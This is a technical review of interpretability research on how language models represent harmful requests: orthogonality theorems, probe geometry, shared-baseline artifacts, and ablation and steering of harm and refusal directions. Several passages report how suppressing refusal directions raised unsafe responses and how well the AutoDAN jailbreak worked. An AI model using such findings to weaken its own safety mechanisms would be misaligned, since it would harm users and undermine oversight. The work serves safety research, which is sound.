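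Adding the difference vector, mammal minus animal, raises the odds of mammals relative to other animals. These odds compare only animals, so adding the animal vector must leave them unchanged. Given the right way of measuring angles, it follows that the animal vector and the difference vector are at right angles.

The way of measuring angles is a substantial assumption. If we stretch all the token vectors along one axis and shrink λ along it by the same factor, every probability stays the same but the angles change. The model's outputs therefore don't determine which concepts are orthogonal. Park and colleagues use a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, are at right angles. They estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

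g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This transformation subtracts the average token vector from each token vector and rescales the results so that they vary equally in every direction. The predicted right angles did not appear in Gemma 2B when the ordinary dot product was used instead.

For example, the vectors for animal, mammal and dog could be (3, 0, 0), (3, √7, 0) and (3, √7, 3), with lengths 3, 4 and 5. Each step down the hierarchy adds a part at right angles to everything above it. The cosine is 3/4 between animal and mammal, 4/5 between mammal and dog, and 3/5 between animal and dog. Harm, violence and assault could have the same three vectors, and assault's squared length of 25 would then divide as in the earlier tree example.

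But the theorem fixes only the angles. A harm vector with a length of 0.5 could also satisfy it, and would account for 1% of assault's squared length. Finding the predicted right angles among kinds of harm would therefore not show whether the general component is large enough to matter.

The theorem also requires every harmful request to be equally harmful, but a question about tax loopholes is much less harmful than one about building a bomb. If the average harmful request projects to 3 on the general harm direction and the average violent request projects to 4, the difference between the violence and harm vectors has a component of 1 along that direction. The difference is therefore not orthogonal to the harm direction, even though violence is still a kind of harm.

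Park and colleagues tested the theorem on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, with concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning in a hierarchy. For Gemma they used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector by linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction that separates the concept's words from other words while keeping them close to one another. They fitted each vector on 70% of the concept's words. The remaining words projected close to the predicted value, and random words projected close to zero. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was also close to zero.

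They then added the vector for "animal rather than plant" to λ. On average, this raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, however, so the theorem holds better for averages than for individual pairs of words, whose odds often moved a good deal.

### Right angles that mean nothing

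Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes the result trivial, especially after whitening, which pushes the token vectors apart. They ran the original code on five categories of randomly chosen objects and on random, untrained unembeddings, and got plots much like those for animals. Words for joy also clustered around zero along the direction for sadness, though one would expect opposites to have negative values.

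They also give an example with an invented hierarchy, in which a model has six tokens, a to f, and whitening turns them into six unit vectors at right angles to each other. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is also a "lant". The blegg vector is the average of its three tokens, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. (Golechha and colleagues add the three tokens instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but the theorem's scaling requires the average.) The theorem therefore holds exactly even for meaningless categories. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its tokens orthogonal, but most can still be nearly orthogonal.

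In reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described several that a revised version had added. One replaces each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is then far from zero. This is a good answer to the argument from high dimensions, because if a child c and a parent p are nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length, the −p in c − p makes its cosine with p about −0.71, and the test fails. Park also noted that the plot of joy words did not use a vector for joy. With a joy vector estimated from the same words, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness-minus-joy was 0.68.

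The bleggs are harder to dismiss, because their right angles come from one set of tokens containing the other. Park and colleagues saw the same effect when they shuffled Gemma's token vectors among the words. The categories became meaningless, but parents were still orthogonal to the differences between child and parent. They therefore estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines for real vectors stayed near zero, while those for shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, close to the −0.24 expected for averages of random vectors when the child is half the size of its parent. The vectors for real mammals share a component that appears in the average of any large sample of them, so changing the sample makes little difference.

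The split-sample test shows that WordNet's categories correspond to something in Gemma's token vectors. It does not cover the layers where researchers usually look for harmfulness, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers open. Later results disagree. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that, averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, parent and child vectors have a cosine of 0.72 and the difference between them is orthogonal to the parent, which would mean that the parent accounts for about half of the child's squared length. The differences for two children of the same parent had a cosine of about −0.30. This could be a real contrast between siblings or the cancelling of remainders described earlier, which gives a mean cosine of −0.33 if a parent's vector is close to the average of four children.

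*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied Park and colleagues' estimator to activations for mathematical concepts in two models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B, and found almost no sign of a hierarchy. Across 120 pairs, each matching a concept with a broader "parent" concept, the cosine that should be 0 in a hierarchy was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for random parents. If the vectors are equally long, the cosine between parent and child is only about 0.1. Nested kinds of harm therefore may not have nested vectors in a model's middle layers.

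### Hierarchies from word co-occurrence

Where the geometry does appear, it may simply come from which words occur together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For example, after adjusting for how common the words are, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They studied word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. These vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of co-occurrence statistics. They proved that if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in a regular tree, the leading eigenvectors separate the large branches first and the smaller ones later.

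A small example with kinds of harm shows why. Suppose the words "assault", "poisoning", "theft" and "fraud" have a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their group (body or property) and 0.2 with words in the other group. The similarity matrix has these eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector (assault, poisoning, theft, fraud) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 | nothing: common to all four |
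| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 | body from property |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | assault from poisoning |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | theft from fraud |

The common component accounts for 1.9/4, or 48%, of the total, although the example's only inputs were the similarities between pairs of words. As with Thomson's bonds, pairwise overlap is enough to produce a general component.

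Nava and Wyart compared their predictions with word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings for many 15-word trees from WordNet. In both, the leading components matched the predicted ones much better than when the words were shuffled. They also built vectors from a curve fitted to how co-occurrence declines with distance, and applied Park and colleagues' test to them. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector, much as in Gemma. It was not exactly orthogonal even without noise, so this account explains the approximate result without assuming exact concept vectors, as the theorem does.

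Hierarchical geometry doesn't require safety training, since it appears in word2vec, which has none. A tree among a model's vectors for violence, fraud and privacy violations would therefore be weak evidence that safety training had organised them that way. Ordinary text about crime might be enough to produce it. Safety training could still lengthen the general component or connect it to refusal, and co-occurrence alone does not explain that connection.

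The theory covers fixed word vectors and leaves out ambiguous words, whereas the activation for a request depends heavily on context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how the activations for about 1,000 words moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They used base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The main component of these movements explained only 7% to 15% of their variance, so no single shift described the effect of context on all the words. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. They also found that co-occurrence could not fully explain why concept geometry is similar between models. This result doesn't contradict Nava and Wyart, who explain a narrower pattern, but it is a reason to be cautious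 about extending their account from words to whole requests.

Concepts can also overlap without one being a kind of the other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) computed 32 directions for pairs of opposites such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard. If these were orthogonal, any three components would account for 9.4% of the variance. The top three accounted for over 45% in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B, and the leading one corresponded closely to good versus bad. Moving a word along one direction also changed how the model rated it on the others, roughly in proportion to their cosines with the first. Vectors for violence and fraud might therefore overlap because both are bad, even if they share no component specific to harm. Comparing them with vectors for things that are bad but harmless to ask about, such as poor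 weather or dull films, would help show whether the overlap reflects harm or only badness in general.

### From child to parent across layers

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies between layers instead of among fixed vectors. Given a text such as "Tokyo is part of", they fitted a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" at one layer to the activation for "Japan" at a later one:

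R(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the child's activation, and W is the average effect of small changes in s on the parent's activation. Applying the map in reverse gives each parent a direction among the activations of its children. A child's predicted parent is the one whose direction gives the largest projection of the child's activation. To change the model's answer, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the old parent's direction from the child's activation at every layer and added the new parent's.

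The experiments tested four Llama and Qwen models on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and were limited to facts the models had already learned. The method was fitted on some branches of each hierarchy, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on others, such as Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, it identified the right parent 75% of the time and successfully changed the model's choice of parent 56% of the time. The figures for a standard linear classifier were 55% and 35% respectively. Random changes of the same size succeeded 0.14% of the time.

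Reading the hierarchy was easier than using it to change the model's answers. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the right parent for 80% of organisms but changed the answer for only 12%. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for all five subjects still identified parents 66% of the time but changed answers only 36% of the time, compared with 51% when each subject had its own map. Maps fitted to one subject often identified parents in another, but using those maps to change answers there mostly failed. If harm is similar, a general probe might detect fraud quite well even if changing the model's behaviour on fraud required a separate direction. But places and organisms have much less in common than fraud and violence do, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference between detecting harm and changing behaviour.

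Sakata and colleagues also checked whether changing a direct parent affected broader categories. If Tokyo's country changes from Japan to France, its continent should change from Asia to Europe. On places in Llama 3.1 8B, when all three levels should have changed, the country changed 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. When a region or continent should have stayed the same, it did so 85% of the time. The broader levels changed more often than the country did, so the model can't always have inferred them from a changed country. The orthogonality theorem suggests an explanation. If the vector for France contains the one for Europe, and Japan's contains Asia's, then subtracting Japan's vector and adding France's also swaps the continents. By the same reasoning, swapping assault for fraud should leave the general harm component unchanged.

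These hierarchies give each item a single parent, which doesn't suit harm so well. A phishing email, for instance, is both a deception and a violation of privacy.

### The shared-baseline effect

If a study subtracts the same harmless average from the average for each category of harm, the mean-difference directions will resemble each other even when the categories have nothing in common.

To see this, let m be a common centre. Suppose the average activation for harm category k is m + a uₖ, where the uₖ are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. Let the harmless average be m + b h, where h also has length one and is at right angles to every uₖ. The mean-difference vector for category k is

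rₖ = (m + a uₖ) − (m + b h) = a uₖ − b h

For two different categories j and k, all the cross terms vanish except the one from the baseline, so rⱼ · rₖ = b². Each vector has a squared length of a² + b². The cosine between them is therefore

ρ = b² / (a² + b²)

When a = b, the cosine is 0.5, because the harmless average and any two category averages form an equilateral triangle, whose sides meet at 60 degrees. The cosine is 0.8 if the harmless prompts are twice as far from the centre as the harmful ones, and 0.1 if they are a third as far. The cosine can therefore depend heavily on which harmless prompts a researcher picks.

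The derivation doesn't depend on any of the prompts being harmful, so the shared component −h need not represent harm, even though it points from harmless prompts towards all the harmful ones. If the harmless prompts were all about cooking, h would represent cooking, and eleven harmless topics such as chess and gardening would show the same cosines when measured against it. That comparison would be a useful control.

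The effect also makes a set of directions look closer to one-dimensional. For n vectors of length one whose pairwise cosines all equal ρ, the matrix of dot products is

G = (1 − ρ)I + ρ11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying G by 1 gives (1 + (n − 1)ρ)1, so the eigenvalue for the common direction is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The other n − 1 eigenvalues are 1 − ρ. They sum to n, the total squared length, so the top singular component's share is

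(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For eleven unrelated directions, the top component's share of the squared length is 9%. With a shared baseline and ρ = 0.5, it rises to 55%, and every category's direction has a cosine of 0.74 with the top component. For CatQA's 55 subcategories the share is 51%, and it approaches ρ as n grows. This share alone can be misleading because the remaining components are all equally small. With eleven categories, it takes nine components to reach 90% of the squared length.

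The orthogonality test would not detect the problem. The vector for harm in general is the average of the category vectors, aū − b h, where ū is the average of the uₖ. Category k differs from it by a(uₖ − ū), and the dot product of the two is a²(uₖ · ū − ū · ū) = a²(1/n − 1/n) = 0. Every category passes the test exactly, although the model has no common harm component. More generally, when the categories are equally large, the differences between their averages and the overall average sum to zero. The dot products of these differences with any harm vector must therefore average to zero, so only their variation between categories is informative.

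Sampling error produces a similar resemblance. Suppose activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the same distribution. A researcher averages the activations for 50 prompts in each harm category and subtracts the average for the same 50 harmless prompts each time. All the resulting vectors contain the same error from the harmless sample, so the expected cosine between any two is about 0.5. With 500 harmless prompts, it falls to 50/(50 + 500), or about 0.09. Drawing a separate harmless sample for each category removes this part of the resemblance, even if the samples cover the same topics.

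Matched harmless prompts deal with the larger part of the problem. If each category has its own harmless average, m + b hₖ, and the hₖ are at right angles to one another and to the uₖ, the product rⱼ · rₖ is zero. If the harmless averages instead have a cosine of q with each other, the category vectors have a cosine of qb²/(a² + b²). With a = b and q = 0.2, that is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Good matches also remove each category's topic. With the paired plans for cannabis and tomatoes, subtraction cancels most of the content about indoor growing and leaves more of what makes the cannabis plan harmful. Matching can't cancel a difference that recurs in every pair. If the harmful versions all mention secrecy, for example, their vectors will share a secrecy component that looks just like general harmfulness.

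## Separate probes for separate kinds of harm

If different kinds of harm have different directions, probes trained on each kind should point in different directions. In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (July 2025), Shah, Angeline and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, from racial hate to tax planning, and found that the probes were nearly parallel. A single harmfulness direction would explain this result, but so would a difference between the datasets, because all the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another.

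### Fifty-five probes

Shah and colleagues trained each probe on ten harmful prompts from its subcategory and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They ran the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated most of them on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They took activations from the attention output, which is what attention adds to the residual stream at each layer, because probes did slightly better there than on the residual stream itself. They used activations from every token of a prompt instead of only the last.

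On held-out data from the same sources, the probes averaged 0.90 in accuracy and 0.97 in AUROC. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The test set was a tenth of the data, so if the researchers split the data by prompt, each probe had only two test prompts. If they split it by token, words from the same question could appear in both the training and test sets.

Training on every token creates another problem. A token's activation reflects only the text up to that point, so the activations for "How can I" at the start of a question are the same whether the rest is about fraud or gardening. The probe is still trained to label those three words harmful if they come from CatQA. It can do this only by using something other than harm, such as the fact that CatQA's prompts are questions while Alpaca's are mostly instructions.

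The probes did much worse on new datasets. Shah and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Average accuracy was 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. In most layers, the probes classified the mathematics problems as harmless, but they missed many harmful requests, especially in the earliest and latest layers. The probes for Qwen missed even more of the harmful requests.

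In 300 prompts from a dataset of toxic web text, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words. This overlap would be expected if the probes had nearly the same direction, but the shared words, which include "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", are more typical of news reports than of harm.

### What an effective rank of one requires

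Shah and colleagues measured how parallel the probes were by putting the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computing its effective rank, the number of singular components needed to reach a chosen share of the vectors' total squared length. At a 95% share, the effective rank was 1 at every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. In Qwen, the rank fell to 1 only at lower shares.

This is a demanding result. By the earlier formula for the top component's share, (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, a share of 95% among 55 vectors requires an average cosine of

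ρ = (0.95 × 55 − 1)/54 = 0.949

Only about 5% of each vector's squared length can then be specific to its subcategory. In the earlier example, with a shared part of length 4 and specific parts of length 3, every cosine is 0.64, the top component accounts for 65% of the total squared length, and reaching 95% takes 48 components. If the probes had measured only harm, that example would be clearly ruled out.

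The shared-baseline effect alone seems unlikely to explain the result. Under that effect, unrelated categories have a cosine of b²/(a² + b²), where a and b are the distances of the harmful and harmless averages from the centre. A cosine of 0.95 requires b² to be 19 times a², so the harmless average would have to be more than four times as far from the centre as the harmful ones. Alpaca is probably too varied for that, though a sample of ten prompts can be quite unrepresentative.

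A difference between the datasets is a more plausible explanation. The mean difference for subcategory k can be written as

rₖ = g + sₖ + d

where g is the harm that all the subcategories share, sₖ is the part specific to one subcategory, and d is everything else that separates CatQA prompts from Alpaca prompts, such as their grammar, length and subject matter. Every harmful prompt came from CatQA and every harmless one from Alpaca, so g and d always appear together. The data determine only their sum. More subcategories, or more prompts from the same two sources, would not help to separate them.

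For example, let g have length 4 and each sₖ length 3, as before, and add a dataset difference d of length 12.4 at right angles to both. The cosines rise from 0.64 to 0.95, and the effective rank at 95% falls from 48 to 1, although the representation of harm has not changed. The dataset difference is about two and a half times as long as the whole harm vector, which is large but not implausible for such different collections of text.

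A classifier can tell two datasets apart by small differences unrelated to harm. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared Alpaca with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. All the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop and most Alpaca prompts did not, so a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly from punctuation alone until Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation. To separate harm from such differences, a study needs harmful and harmless prompts in the same style, like the 100 matched pairs that Park and colleagues built for each of CatQA's 11 main categories.

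These calculations apply exactly to mean differences but only approximately to trained probes. If a logistic regression starts from zero weights and is trained on equal amounts of both classes, its first training step is proportional to the mean difference. Further training turns the weight vector away from directions in which activations vary for other reasons. Probes that started from the same random weights would also retain part of those weights, which would raise the cosines between them. The singular components depend on the lengths of the probes' weight vectors as well as their directions, so a few long vectors could dominate them.

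### Small samples

Ten prompts are not many for estimating a direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much such estimates vary. It repeatedly estimated a refusal direction from a new draw of 32 harmful prompts that a model refused and 32 harmless prompts that it answered, all from the same category. Directions for the same category typically had cosines of 0.95 or more with each other, while those for different categories had lower cosines.

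Suppose the same-category cosine is exactly 0.95 and falls short of 1 only because of sampling error. The squared length of the error is then 1/0.95 − 1 = 5.3% of the true direction's squared length. With ten prompts per class, it would be 16.8%, and the cosine would fall to 1/1.168 = 0.86. If every estimate used the same ten harmless prompts, half of that 16.8% would be shared, and the cosine would be 1.084/1.168 = 0.93.

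The 55 probes for different kinds of harm were therefore at least as similar as one might expect from 55 estimates of a single direction. The comparison is rough, because those refusal directions came from one token position and Shah's probes from all tokens. But it fits the idea that the probes shared a very large component, and that both noise and the parts specific to each probe were small by comparison. A difference between datasets could easily be as large as that shared component.

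The small samples also limit what the study can show about a hierarchy. Shah and colleagues sorted the 55 probes into clusters and compared these with CatQA's 11 categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The index averaged 0.0003 over the layers and never exceeded 0.072. This is some evidence against a tree that follows CatQA's categories. However, if all the probes share 95% of their squared length, the clusters depend on the remaining 5%, which could be mostly noise. CatQA's categories also overlap, so a sensible clustering might well group questions about weapons from two categories.

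### A second round of probes

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. In Llama, average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and average AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96. If harmfulness were a single direction, the new probes should have failed. The researchers suggest that each subcategory may have a more complex, nonlinear representation.

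A simpler explanation is that removing a probe's direction usually leaves part of the mean difference for a new probe to use. The new probes were again mostly parallel. In every layer, one direction was enough to account for 84% of their squared length (an effective rank of 1), which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.84. Probes that had picked up separate signals for weapons, scams and so on should have pointed in more varied directions, so a leftover part of one large difference fits the result better.

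Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test but removed the mean difference instead of a probe's direction. He estimated it from 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, then fitted a new direction to what was left after removal. In four small instruction-tuned models, the new direction had an average AUROC of 0.598, and in the two Qwen models it was close to chance, at 0.516 and 0.540. These results seem to differ from Shah's largely because the two studies removed different things. The low figures don't show that harm has only one direction, since removing the mean difference takes away most of what a linear probe could use, however many kinds of harm contributed to it.

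### Ablation and steering

Shah and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They ablated either all 55 directions or only the dominant one, the top singular component, at the five layers where the probes had done best on new datasets. They gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and a second model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each response was safe. To check that the model remained useful, they measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

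| Ablation | Llama: safe responses | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: safe responses | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| All 55 directions | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Dominant direction | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The change from 0.89 to 0.91 is two prompts out of 100. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the change is too small to interpret. The MMLU scores may also be noisy, since there is no obvious reason why removing a harmfulness direction would improve general knowledge by five points.

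The lack of a clear effect is also only weak evidence that the directions don't matter. With the attention output ablated at just five layers, the other 27 layers and all the feed-forward networks can still write the same information into the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, ablated their refusal direction at every layer.

Steering had a much larger effect. Shah and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the dominant direction v and rescaled the result to the activation's original length:

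x′ = |x| (x − αv)/|x − αv|

At the best steering strength, all 100 of Llama's responses were safe, with a small loss of accuracy on MMLU. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN on AdvBench prompts from 94% to 50%. AutoDAN is an attack that rewrites a harmful prompt over many rounds until the model complies. In Qwen, steering made responses to JailbreakBench safer with little change on MMLU, but AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. Steering along a dominant direction computed from Llama's residual stream brought no consistent improvement.

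So the direction can change what Llama does, but it isn't clear that it does so by representing harm. If the model used the direction to recognise harmful requests, subtracting it should make the model more willing to answer them, but the model refused more. One possible explanation is that singular value decomposition leaves the sign of each component arbitrary, so unless the researchers fixed the sign, subtracting v might have added harmfulness.

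Large interventions can also change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the chosen direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) suppressed a refusal direction in RWKV-6, a language model that uses recurrence instead of attention. The share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response rose from 3% to 55%. Suppressing a random direction raised it to 32%, which is more than half of the same increase, so a random direction of the same size is an important comparison for any steering result.

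### Testing probes on new kinds of harm

A more direct way to look for a general component is to test a probe on a kind of harm it wasn't trained on. If different kinds of harm had unrelated directions, the probe would perform no better than chance.

Bosco and Srinivasan left out one of BeaverTails' 14 categories at a time, and their probes still scored almost perfectly. This is evidence against the categories having unrelated directions, but it doesn't show that harm is one direction. The probes would also score almost perfectly if the categories shared a general component and each had a sizeable specific component too.

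They found a larger drop on XSTest, which contrasts safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", with unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. When they left the hardest category out of training, the probe's AUROC on it was 0.78. This could mean that the category has a sizeable component of its own, which the probe had no chance to learn, or that the category is hard for any probe. Comparing this score with the score of a probe trained on that category would help distinguish these explanations.

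Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, divided XSTest's prompts into eight groups, each with safe and unsafe prompts that share wording, then trained probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. In four base models, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, which was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than for a classifier that used only the text. The probes therefore detected something common to unsafe prompts in different groups that word choice does not fully explain.

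XSTest's groups are mostly kinds of ambiguity, though, such as homonyms and figurative language. Only a few, such as privacy and discrimination, resemble kinds of harm. A probe may therefore succeed on a new group by recognising the same kind of harm behind a different play on words. This makes the test less informative than training a probe only on violence and testing it on fraud.

Several other studies test probes on whole datasets left out of training. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), Sim and Park trained probes on six safety benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, using nine models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best single-layer probe averaged an AUROC of 0.941 on new prompts from the training benchmarks, but 0.842 on the benchmark left out. Scores based on mean differences and combined across layers fell much less, from 0.911 to 0.889.

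Sim and Park also measured the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, relative to the spread within each group. On the training benchmarks, this gap was 2.7 for trained probes and 1.0 for mean differences. On the held-out benchmark, trained probes kept 43% of their gap, while mean differences kept all of theirs. On the three hardest benchmarks, trained probes kept 31% and mean differences kept 92%.

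Trained probes may rely on features specific to their training data, while a mean difference over many benchmarks may come closer to what harmful prompts have in common. This may partly explain why Shah's probes, each trained on 20 prompts, did so badly on HarmBench. But benchmarks differ in style, in how people labelled them and in the harms they cover, so a drop in performance from one benchmark to another doesn't measure how different two kinds of harm are.

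Interventions can be tested in the same way. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) derived steering directions from data on one kind of harm (cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity) and applied them to the other two. Steering with probe directions transferred poorly, and training the method on one kind of harm sometimes made models less safe in general. These results are weak evidence about whether kinds of harm share a direction, because the method hardly worked even when trained on general safety data, reducing the success rate of one jailbreak only from 41.1% to 40.9%. Ordinary preference training reduced that rate to 2.7% and transferred better between kinds of harm.

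Transfer tests also need categories that don't overlap. If a probe is trained on questions about weapons under "illegal activity", its training data already covers part of "physical harm". *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) addresses this problem in an experiment on a model's weights. The researchers used requests from one category of harm to choose which weights to remove, then tested the altered model on requests from another. Beforehand, they removed every request that belonged to both categories and checked the results by hand. They conclude that different types of harm share a mechanism for generating harmful responses. A model could have this shared mechanism and still use partly separate directions to recognise harmful requests, so it would be worth separating the categories for probes in the same way.

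## Wording, layer, language and training stage as rival explanations

Two kinds of harm can have similar vectors because a model represents them as related, or because people ask about them in similar words. The vectors also depend on which layer, tokens and language a researcher uses, and on how far the model has been trained. In a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace followed seven kinds of harm through the training of one model and found that some of the structure existed before training began.

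### Seven kinds of harm during training

In work they call exploratory, Maruyama and Pace studied Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released saved copies, called checkpoints, from every stage of its training. They used 39 checkpoints, from the randomly initialised network, through pretraining on ordinary text, to the finished chat model. They took prompts from the seven most common BeaverTails categories: discrimination, drugs and weapons, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. To get a direction for each category at each checkpoint, they averaged the layer-15 activations of 1,000 prompts and subtracted an average for harmless prompts from Alpaca. They computed a general harm direction in the same way from a balanced mixture of all seven categories.

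In the finished model, the seven directions overlap but remain distinct. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs form a fairly tight cluster. Discrimination and hate speech are farther from that cluster, and privacy is the clearest outlier. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the model has a shared harm component alongside lasting differences between categories.

The evidence for a shared component is weaker than the evidence for lasting differences between categories. All seven vectors subtract Alpaca prompts, and this shared baseline would make them overlap even if the categories had nothing in common. The general direction is also an average that includes every category, so it would overlap somewhat with each of them anyway. A shared baseline raises cosines, so it is unlikely to have produced the differences. But subtracting Alpaca prompts does not remove a category's topic,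 so privacy may look distinct only because questions about addresses and passwords are unlike questions about weapons.

The main reason for caution is that the same grouping was already visible in the randomly initialised network, which knew nothing about harm. Such a network gives each token its own random vector, and its attention is close to a plain average over earlier tokens. The vector for category k is then roughly

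rₖ ≈ Σₜ (pₖ(t) − q(t)) eₜ

where eₜ is the random vector for token t, pₖ(t) is how often that token occurs in the category's prompts, and q(t) is how often it occurs in the harmless ones. The random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between two categories mostly reflects how similar their words are.

For example, suppose that every question about violence or fraud ends in a question mark and no harmless prompt does. Half of the violence questions contain "kill", half of the fraud questions contain "card", and half of the harmless prompts contain "list". Relative to the harmless prompts, the differences in frequency of "?", "kill", "card" and "list" are (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5) for violence and (1, 0, 0.5, −0.5) for fraud. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.83 before the network has learned anything.

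Because the prompts were the same at every checkpoint, wording alone can't explain changes between checkpoints. The angles between categories changed most between initialisation and step 100,000 of pretraining, and much less afterwards. The directions themselves changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when the base model learned from examples to answer as an assistant. The privacy and hate speech directions also moved somewhat closer to the general direction at this stage. Fine-tuning may have linked these categories to a broader harm signal. It may also have moved the average for Alpaca prompts away from all the harmful averages, which would raise the cosines even without such a link.

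Llorente-Saguer also found that fine-tuning rotates the harm direction. The angle between the base and chat versions' directions was 17 to 39 degrees in three families of small models and 73 degrees in Gemma 3. The base Gemma model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 when applied to the chat version. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it detected only 17.5% of harmful ones, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

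A turning direction does not rule out a stable hierarchy. If training applies the same rotation Q to every category's vector, then

(Q rⱼ) · (Q rₖ) = rⱼ · rₖ

and all the angles between categories stay the same. Olmo's later training roughly fits this description, since the directions for all seven categories turned together while the pattern among them changed little.

Maruyama and Pace also added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished model. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced garbled text or, after rescaling, no reliable change in refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest effects, and directions taken after fine-tuning could make the model refuse almost everything. Subtracting the directions reduced refusals only slightly.

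The direction from the untrained network separated harmful from harmless prompts well at later checkpoints. Steering is therefore better evidence than this separation that the model learned something about harm during pretraining, although refusal is only a proxy for recognising harm.

### Question marks and final words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm probes depend on wording. They trained these classifiers on the last token's activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same sources as the training data. But when they trained probes on Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful questions, the probes flagged only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench.

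A probable reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to detect questions would miss nearly all the harmful instructions. The low figures also depend on the threshold, because a probe can miss every harmful prompt and still score most of them above the harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to harmful and harmless instructions after removing their final punctuation. The direction separated HarmBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

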